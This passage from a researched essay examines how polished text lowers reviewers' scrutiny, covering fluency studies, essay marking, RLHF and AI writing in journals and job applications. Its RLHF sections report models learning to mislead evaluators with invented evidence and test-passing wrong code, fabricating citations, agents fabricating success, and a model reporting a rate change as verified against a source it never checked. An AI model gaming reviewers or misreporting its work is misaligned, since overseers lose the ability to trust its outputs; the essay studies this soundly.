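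It also depends on a sender who wants to hear about problems. In its closing advice, Atlassian recommends polish as a sign of effort when the sender wants a quick review and is "less interested in receiving critique". Someone with an unchecked report and a deadline is in that position.

### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

Polish might mislead readers because it makes text easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease "fluency" and have found that people sometimes treat it as a sign of truth. In the classic experiment on reading, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students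 judged the less visible statements true at the rate that chance would predict and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. A statement's colour is no evidence of its truth, so the students must have mistaken easy reading for something else, perhaps familiarity.

The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. The belief that fluency makes claims seem truer rests largely on studies of repetition, which raises judged truth by about half a standard deviation. The main meta-analyses also cover repetition. They include *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) and the newest, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. A manager usually reads a report once, so this evidence has little bearing on polish.

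The evidence that legible statements seem truer has become weaker. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, one of them preregistered, that tested whether a high-contrast statement seems truer, especially when it follows several low-contrast ones. It didn't in either case, even though the higher contrast did make reading easier, as participants' faster reading showed. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

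Some evidence suggests that rough presentation makes people more careful. In *Hard-to-read font reduces the causality bias*, participants judged whether one event caused another when the two were unrelated. Those who worked with an easy-to-read font strongly overestimated the connection, and a hard-to-read font reduced the error. However, attempts to improve learning with hard-to-read fonts have had mixed results.

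The theory fits Atlassian's experiment badly. Aktepe and Heck took faster reading as evidence that a text was more fluent. By that measure, the unpolished proposal was the more fluent one, yet its readers found more of the flaws. So ease of reading probably didn't mislead people about the help desk. Their belief that the draft was finished, or that its author had worked hard on it, is a more likely cause.

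### Bad spelling and marks for content

Experiments on essay marking give much firmer evidence that surface errors affect how people judge content. Researchers usually make two versions of one student essay that differ only in spelling or grammar, and give them to different markers. In *It Is More Than Just the Message*, Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) pooled the results, most of them from markers who were scoring the content. On average, spelling errors lowered the mark by 0.38 standard deviations and grammar errors by 0.56. Those drops would move an essay from the 50th percentile to roughly the 35th for spelling and the 29th for grammar.

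Each of these averages comes from five experiments, and the spelling penalty doesn't consistently rise with the number of errors. In one experiment, misspelling 3% of an essay's words lowered its mark by 0.59 standard deviations. In another, by Chase in 1968, misspelling 13% didn't lower the mark at all. The essays and markers differed, so the number of errors may still matter, but the results suggest that the penalty depends heavily on who is marking and what they are marking. The penalty may be more consistent in short messages, where *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* reports that each further error reduces the reader's trust by a similar amount.

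Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, examined which judgments the errors distort. They gave 51 trainee teachers four argumentative essays by secondary-school students of English, two strong and two weak. Each essay had one version with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and another with seven. The trainees rated six qualities unrelated to spelling. They rated the badly spelled versions lower on five of the six, including how well the student had supported the arguments, but not on the introduction and conclusion. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where one feature affects the judgment of an unrelated one.

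Spelling shifted the trainees' judgment of the argument, but they still rated the strong essays well above the weak ones on every scale, however many errors the essays contained.

In a second study, Jansen and colleagues tested a remedy similar to Atlassian's label. Before marking, 30 trainees read a sentence saying that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments of texts. Another 36 read only a general request to be balanced and fair. The specific warning reduced the effect of spelling on three of the six qualities, including support for arguments, and made no significant difference to the others. This result is more modest than "almost entirely", but it is better evidence than Atlassian offers for its label, because Jansen and colleagues measured the judgments themselves and not only people's willingness to make them.

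These studies only partly address the problem of unchecked work, because they measured marks and did not count the weaknesses that teachers overlooked in the clean versions. A teacher who marks an argument down because of its spelling may still have seen every weakness in it. The studies do establish that people use surface quality as a proxy for the quality of an argument, even when told to ignore the surface.

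A tidier appearance can lower a writer's score. Graham and colleagues also pooled experiments in which researchers typed out handwritten essays with all their errors intact, and the typed copies scored 0.48 standard deviations lower. Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, partly confirmed the penalty and examined whether errors are simply more visible in print. Markers' expectations may also matter. Graham and colleagues mention an earlier study whose markers gave handwriters the benefit of the doubt but expected typed work to be fully edited.

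As of 2026, Atlassian's participants were 1.7 times as likely to credit the author with high effort when the work was polished, although most of them must have known that a chatbot can polish rough notes in seconds. Polish might stop impressing readers if they adjust their expectations to the tool.

### Authors who left AI text alone

People who put their own work into a text and stand to gain from its success might read it more carefully than outside markers and reviewers do. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such people change. The researchers took 45 computer science papers from leading conferences and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to each edit three abstracts, either the original human ones or the model's, to get them past a panel of reviewers. A participant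 whose abstract convinced at least two of three reviewers could earn a $15 bonus on top of the $15 fee.

Authors who didn't know where the abstracts came from changed about 310 characters in the human-written abstracts and 245 in the model's. They rated the model's abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 against 68, and the more readable an abstract seemed, the less they edited it. Poor quality is unlikely to explain the heavier editing of the human abstracts, which had appeared at some of the best conferences in the field.

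Other authors learned the source in advance, and they edited both kinds of abstract less. Changes to the human abstracts fell to 248 characters, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that authors were showing respect for a human writer. Changes to the AI abstracts fell to 211 characters, a drop that could be chance, so telling people that a model wrote the text did not make them change more of it. The gap between human and AI text was no longer statistically significant.

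Reviewers in Hazra and colleagues' experiment compared each edited abstract with the published original, without knowing the edited version's source. They accepted 71% of the abstracts that began as undisclosed AI text and 73% of those that began as undisclosed human text, a difference well within chance. So the authors' light editing did no measurable harm here. But an author who changes less may also have checked less, which would matter if a model had misreported a result. The experiment can't show how often authors would miss such an error, because the researchers planted no mistakes in the abstracts.

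### Where experience helps

In Atlassian's experiment, participants under 30 and entry-level employees showed steep drops in flaw detection when the proposal was polished. Managers and people over 45 showed no meaningful change, and Atlassian calls them "largely immune". That is too strong. Atlassian doesn't report the size of these subgroups, which are necessarily smaller than the full groups of about 300. If 100 people over 45 read each version, and polish reduced their detection rate from 50% to 39%, as in the earlier example, a standard test would miss the drop about two times in three. The results for managers and people over 45 also aren't independent, since managers tend to be older.

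Hazra and colleagues found that authors with doctorates reversed the general pattern, making more changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones. Less experienced authors seem to have mistaken the model's fluency for quality, while those with doctorates probably recognised its stylistic patterns and wanted to remove them. Experience of academic writing mattered, but general familiarity with AI tools and trust in them made little difference.

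In other settings, experience doesn't protect people. The practising teachers in Graham's meta-analysis also gave badly spelled essays lower marks for content, and in one experiment 150 of them lowered those marks by half a standard deviation. The markers in Chase's study, who showed no effect, were still in training. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* describes two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores were slightly more closely related to essay length than novices' scores were. Earlier work by Fazio and colleagues, which *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines, found that knowing the facts doesn't reliably stop repetition from making false statements seem truer.

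These results are compatible if people catch a fault because they have experience of that particular fault. A manager who has watched a company build an internal site that nobody visited will ask about adoption, however well the proposal reads. A teacher who has marked essays for years has no similar reason to distrust length, because longer essays often are better. This explanation is a guess, and nobody appears to have repeated Atlassian's experiment with reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

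The best evidence about experienced reviewers at work comes from software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools, using records of 300 million work events. After coding agents arrived, reviews took longer, as they did in Atlassian's experiment, but here the reviewers also wrote more comments and sent a larger share of updates back for revision. They had advantages over someone reading a proposal or rating a chatbot's answers for its training, because they could run the code and would have to work with it afterwards. The records include only the faults that reviewers raised. If the agents' code had more faults, reviewers could have missed a larger share of them while still writing more comments.

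## How training on human approval removes the errors people notice

Readers in Atlassian's experiment raised fewer objections to a polished proposal. Language model companies have trained their models partly on judgments from readers with the same weakness, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so it should quickly reduce the mistakes people notice, but reduce the ones they miss slowly or not at all.

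### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions because developers trained it to predict text and then to imitate example answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. They adjust it until the answers people picked score higher than the ones people rejected. In the usual formula, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the odds that a person prefers the first are e^(r₁ − r₂) to 1, so a gap of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1.

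The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. People don't read most of these answers because human ratings are slow and expensive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct answers, but they collect the opinions of people with limited time and train on a program's imitation of those opinions. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the rater's approval as the measure being optimized.

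### One thousand answers

Suppose a model makes a visible error in 200 of every 1,000 answers and, independently, a hidden error in 200. A rater compares two answers that are alike except that one contains an error. Raters notice a visible error 95% of the time, but hurried raters notice a hidden error only 10% of the time. When raters notice an error, they choose the other answer, and when they notice nothing, they choose at random.

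An answer without the visible error then wins 97.5% of comparisons (95% plus half of the remaining 5%), or odds of 39 to 1. An answer without the hidden error wins 55%, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. If the reward model learns these preferences exactly and training shifts the language model's odds by the same factors, the odds of a visible error fall from 200:800 to 200:31,200, while the odds of a hidden error fall only to about 200:978.

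| Errors per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training, hurried raters | After training, raters who catch 60% of hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden | 200 | 170 | 59 |

Training harder on the hurried judgments doesn't help much. If both factors apply twice, visible errors practically disappear, but 143 hidden ones remain. Giving raters more time helps far more than this extra training.

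In this example hidden errors still become rarer, because raters who miss them choose at random. But some errors make an answer more attractive. Suppose one answer contains an invented figure and the other states that the figure is unavailable. A tenth of raters spot the invention and reject that answer, and 70% of the rest prefer the answer with a figure. The answer with the invented figure then wins 63% of comparisons, and training raises the number of such errors from 200 to about 300. Much of the dispute about RLHF concerns how often this happens in practice.

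### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Grammar and spelling mistakes had no measurable effect, probably because they were already rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of the texts.

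The researchers then varied the tone by giving models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. They compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so their annotation isn't a neutral standard, but it probably took more care than a crowdworker had time for.

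Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Raters may have rewarded the tone, but better answers may also just sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is weak because the two models differed in many other ways.

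### More approval for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues measured how people's judgments change when a model goes through the whole training procedure. In the question-answering task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments.

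The team trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

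| After RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| True correctness | hardly changed | hardly changed | hardly changed |
| Wrong human judgments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approvals | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A false approval occurs when a reviewer accepts work that is wrong. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Lack of effort doesn't explain this either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests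 for them.

Before training, the model might begin an argument by defending answer A and end it by defending B, and evaluators easily caught this contradiction. After training, its arguments were consistent, even when they supported the wrong answer. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with apparent quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

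The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators preferred to look first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the start of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. These programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One evaluator accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests for that problem, but rejected the untrained model's attempt, which passed 58%.

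### What the model was never shown

The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had meant to build on it, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report that the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of examples the shortened story no longer contained enough to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story and had no way to check the answers against it.

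In a rerun of the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it. Someone rating a single answer could not have noticed the repetition, but anyone reading fifty in a row would have.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; guessing would give 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

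Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because a hurried person can't check a long passage either. That is a fair description of hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the language model saw only the opening of the story. The original experiment is best read as an extreme case, equivalent to setting the rate at which raters notice hidden errors to zero in the example above. It still shows that real people with the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers from a model trained this way, though not how large the effect is in a competent training process.

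The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. So nobody knows whether evaluators would have caught more or fewer of the 28% of answers that were still wrong, which is what a reviewer would want to know. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the model could write only 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense code, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

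A later study, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before that training and 56.7% after it. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate sharply, but only in the trained versions. Naboulsi also built a simple judge that used surface features of the citations and did not check whether the works existed. It rated the trained versions' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

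This looks like the invented figure in the example, and approval from hurried raters may well be the cause. But an assistant that has learned to do what people ask will also supply citations when asked, whatever the raters liked. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

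### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

Where a computer can check the answer, developers can avoid rewarding mistakes that human raters miss. In mathematics a program compares the model's result with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests, so a polished wrong answer earns no reward. Wen and colleagues tried this with their own models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. In the question-answering task, the arguments became less convincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators more often said they were unsure.

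Much of the progress since then has come in fields where such checks exist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and computer-checked progress that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Training that only improves how the work looks can't explain these results.

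But the check must be thorough. Wen's programming task also used an automatic reward, for passing two easy tests, and the model learned to pass easy tests. Naboulsi describes an audit by Zhong and colleagues that found 16% of 1,968 benchmark tasks exploitable. A check on the final answer also does not test the reasoning. Naboulsi discusses work by Ren and colleagues, who found that models reached correct answers by invalid shortcuts at a rate of 2.2% on easy scientific problems and 37.4% on the hardest. A reader who relies on the explanation as well as the answer still has to check the explanation.

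Most office work, such as a strategy memo, can't be checked against an answer key or a set of tests, so training for it is likely to keep using people's opinions, or a model's imitation of them.

### Using models to find the faults

Another remedy is to give raters a model that points out faults, which would raise the 10% in the example without giving them more time. Wen and colleagues list several such schemes, including written critiques and debates between models, but note that researchers had rarely tested them on errors that were hard to see. They tested one detection method, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad output. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen's model.

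Newer evidence is mixed. AI bug reports have improved a great deal, but a maintainer can confirm a bug by running the program. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step of 2,620 long runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and marked the first mistake in each run. Current models could not reliably find that mistake. Most of the first mistakes were errors of reasoning and planning, and some agents fabricated success.

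A false objection can also spoil work that was right. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the external Treasury feed could show a change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had the file edited anyway, checked that the edit had gone through, and reported that the rate card now matched the "live Treasury snapshot". A manager who read that report would reasonably think that someone had compared the rate with its source, but the model had checked only the edit.

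### Hidden errors in long delegated work

Errors like this can accumulate when people ask a model to edit a document many times in a row. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage without an answer key by asking a model to make a change and then undo it, so that a perfect model would return the original. One task was to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. They chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and compared the result with the original document. They did this for documents from 52 fields, ranging from accounting to music notation.

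The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. These percentages come from a weighted score for each kind of document (in a recipe, ingredients count for 40%), so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences were wrong.

The weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reviewer who knows a ledger may notice a missing page, but a changed amount is harder to spot. Around 80% or more of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points, between stretches of nearly perfect editing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a failure in 6.5% of runs within the first two edits and in 38% within twenty, so a user who carefully checks the first edit and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the rest.

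*DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on complex documents, similarly found that edits often looked plausible where the agent made them but broke formulas or structure elsewhere in the file.

Laban and colleagues tested models from March 2026 or earlier, and models had been improving fast. OpenAI's went from preserving 15% to 72% in 16 months. Python code was an exception to the losses, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly, perhaps because developers can train models on code that a computer checks. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, emphasises that the study was a stress test with almost no human checking between steps, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, though the basic tools the researchers tried made the results slightly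 worse.

### Right once and right every time

Models have become more accurate on simple tasks, not just better at looking right. The best current figures come from Kelly and colleagues at Google, whose test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in mid-2026. By November the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working alone, without tools, had scored 91% on the original versions of the questions. Within one product line, accuracy rose from 86% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 93% for Fable 5.2.

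The questions come in groups of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the top five models averaged 86%. Relying on a model for the same routine task every day is more like this test than like a single try.

Asking a model the same question again exposes some of its errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the wrong answers came from questions that a model got right on other tries, and the other half came from questions it got wrong every time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and would have been right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, so almost all of its few mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time. A user who repeats one of these questions to be safe will get the same wrong answer and probably trust it more.

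The wording of a wrong answer gives readers little warning. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so doubt may be just as common in those. About three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so these rates don't apply to written reports.

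As answers become more accurate, it is safer to accept one without checking, but a reader who does check is less likely to learn anything. Suppose the share of documents with a hidden error falls from 20% to 2%, and a hurried reader still catches one in ten of these errors. The reader goes from finding an error in every 50 documents to finding one in every 500, and now has about an 82% chance of finding none in 100 documents, even though two of them are likely to be wrong.

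## Manuscripts and job applications after good writing became cheap

If anyone can produce good writing in seconds, readers might stop treating it as a sign of good work. Researchers have looked for this change in academic manuscripts and job applications, where they have records from before and after ChatGPT. Their studies concern the quality of research and the effort or ability of applicants, and none recorded whether a person had checked a text before sending it, so they are evidence about checking only by analogy. The analogy is closest for job applications, because a proposal that addressed the details of an advertised job used to be evidence that the applicant had read them.

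### Output before and after adoption

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect language model use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022 and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that a model had altered, and counted a paper as model-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

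The researchers treated each author's first assisted paper as the start of their language model use, and compared the change in monthly output with that of authors who had no assisted papers. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. By group, the rise ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, on arXiv, to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, on bioRxiv.

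These figures may not reflect any real gain. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026), a critique with almost the same title as the paper it criticizes, showed that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper is enough to create an apparent rise in output. Suppose an author posts ten papers a year at random times, the detector flags three in ten, and using a model has no effect on output. Before the first flagged paper, only unflagged papers count, and the author posts seven of those a year. Afterwards all ten count, so output seems to rise by 43%. Authors who never have a flagged paper show no such jump, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove the false rise.

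Renault and colleagues found similar rises on arXiv in three separate tests: flagging papers at random, flagging papers that contained ordinary words such as "from", and moving the whole analysis to a period before ChatGPT. Researchers may still be writing more papers with the help of models, and submissions have grown, but this method can't show how much any author's output changed. The critique doesn't cover the study's other main finding, about writing style.

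### Complex abstracts and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard readability formula, with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores −29. Using longer words, so that the average reaches 2.0 syllables, raises the score to −12. The score doesn't measure grammar, clarity or accuracy.

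The researchers measured the quality of preprints posted since 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by mid-2024. Among papers without detected model use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared, but among assisted papers they were less likely to.

This wording suggests a change over time, but Kusumegi and colleagues found a difference between assisted and unassisted papers that all date from 2023 or later. They assume that papers written before ChatGPT resembled the unassisted ones, which is plausible and agrees with earlier research. An editor usually can't tell the two kinds apart, and in a mixed pile the positive and negative links between complexity and quality partly cancel. Complexity then becomes a weak guide to quality, which may be why some accounts say the link has vanished.

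The reversal came mainly from vocabulary and much less from sentence length. It also appeared for promotional words, which made up 1.64% of the words in assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in the others.

One possible explanation is that complexity reflects how much of the writing the authors left to a model. Models tend to use longer words than researchers do, so the most complex of the assisted abstracts may be those the authors changed least. Those authors may also have taken less trouble over the research. The study can't test this because it has no record of how the authors worked.

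### Harder to read at Organization Science

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to Organization Science, a leading management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the increase since its release may be larger. Heavier use of AI in writing accounts for nearly all of the 42% increase, and the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell.

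The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average Flesch Reading Ease score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026, enough to move a typical abstract from the middle of the range to about the hardest tenth. Kusumegi and colleagues, who used the same formula with the sign reversed, describe writing with low Flesch scores as complex and found that unassisted papers written this way were more likely to be published, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues describe it as poor writing.

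AI-written abstracts at Organization Science contained more long words, more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but also fewer hedges and more specific details. An author who asks a model for a more professional version may get correct, confident prose that takes longer to understand. This may also explain why people read the polished proposal more slowly in Atlassian's experiment.

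The editors didn't treat this prose as a sign of good research. Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and followed the submissions made since ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
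| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Poor readability explains little of this pattern. A difference of one standard deviation in readability changed the chance of immediate rejection by only two or three percentage points. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were reacting to weak content and probably didn't recognise that a model had written the text.

AI use may not have made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, a higher AI score was no longer significantly associated with the decision. The scores may mostly show which authors rely heavily on models. But this comparison can use only authors who submitted more than once, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

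Judging the content took a lot of work. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Over 30% of recent reviews show some AI use. When two people reviewed the same manuscript, the review with the higher AI score tended to have more about theory and less about data. This is worrying if the faults are in the data, although AI-written reviews had no measurable effect on the editors' decisions.

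### Missed AI use and imperfect measures of quality

Detectors miss some AI use, which may bias comparisons of assisted and unassisted papers. An author who revises a model's draft line by line will probably remove many of the words that models overuse, and a detector may then classify the paper as unassisted. That leaves the assisted group with the papers whose authors changed the least. If authors who revise carefully also tend to do careful research, the comparison will make model use look worse than it is.

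Gartenberg and colleagues used AI for outlining, phrasing and other tasks in writing their article, then revised it extensively by hand. Pangram scored the article 8.8%, which puts it in the lowest category of their own table.

In an independent evaluation that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts as AI-generated. Other detectors have done much worse on scientific prose. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports a test on 100 abstracts and versions of them polished by ChatGPT. Fast-DetectGPT flagged two of the originals and three of the polished versions, while DetectLLM flagged 17 of each.

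Kusumegi and colleagues trained their own method on scientific abstracts, which should help its accuracy. Its estimates correlated fairly well with the commercial detector GPTZero's (0.64) but poorly with another published method's (0.15 to 0.30). The finding about complexity is therefore more reliable for papers with obvious model use than for those near the 10% threshold.

Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. A preprint from January 2023 had about 18 months to appear in a journal before the count ended, while one from May 2024 had about a month. If assisted papers were newer on average, they had less time. Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for month and field, and the reversal remained. They also found it in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Since every paper there faced the same timetable, this is good evidence that delay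 alone doesn't explain the reversal.

Still, publication and review scores reflect reviewers' judgments, and reviewers overlook hidden errors such as hallucinated references. A weak paper rejected by one journal can also be published in another. Of the manuscripts that Organization Science had rejected, 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% later appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of those below 15%. The higher figure represents only about eight papers, none in a selective journal, so it doesn't show that AI-written papers do better after rejection. But a study that counts any peer-reviewed publication as success will include some papers that a stricter journal had rejected.

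### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

The strongest before-and-after evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well proposals suited the job by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare them with the job posts and give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concern tailoring, such as whether the proposal shows that the worker read the details and understood how difficult the task was. The other four are more general and include clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counts double, but a proposal gets no points for it if the worker had sent nearly the same text to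 another employer. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

To value this score in dollars, they estimated how much lower a rival's bid had to be to offset a better proposal. Bids ranged from $30 to $250.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
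| Value of one extra point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |
| Value of one standard deviation in proposal score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation in reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The value of each point in a proposal's score fell by nearly two thirds. The value of a standard deviation fell less because the scores had spread out. Proposals differed more than before, but employers gave those differences less weight.

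Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer reading the job post and writing the proposal usually produced a more tailored one, and those whose proposals scored higher for tailoring more often finished the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, and workers who spent longer on them had lower scores.

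By 2024 a high score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The test included only 1,659 hired workers, but that was enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still predicted a good rating almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time. They had been inferring it from the proposal, much as readers took clean prose as a sign that someone had checked the work, until the tool made that inference unreliable.

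Even before ChatGPT, employers on this website placed no significant value on polish alone, as measured by the four general criteria, probably because a worker could write one good proposal and paste it into a hundred applications. Tailoring was the signal that took effort, since a worker had to do it again for every job.

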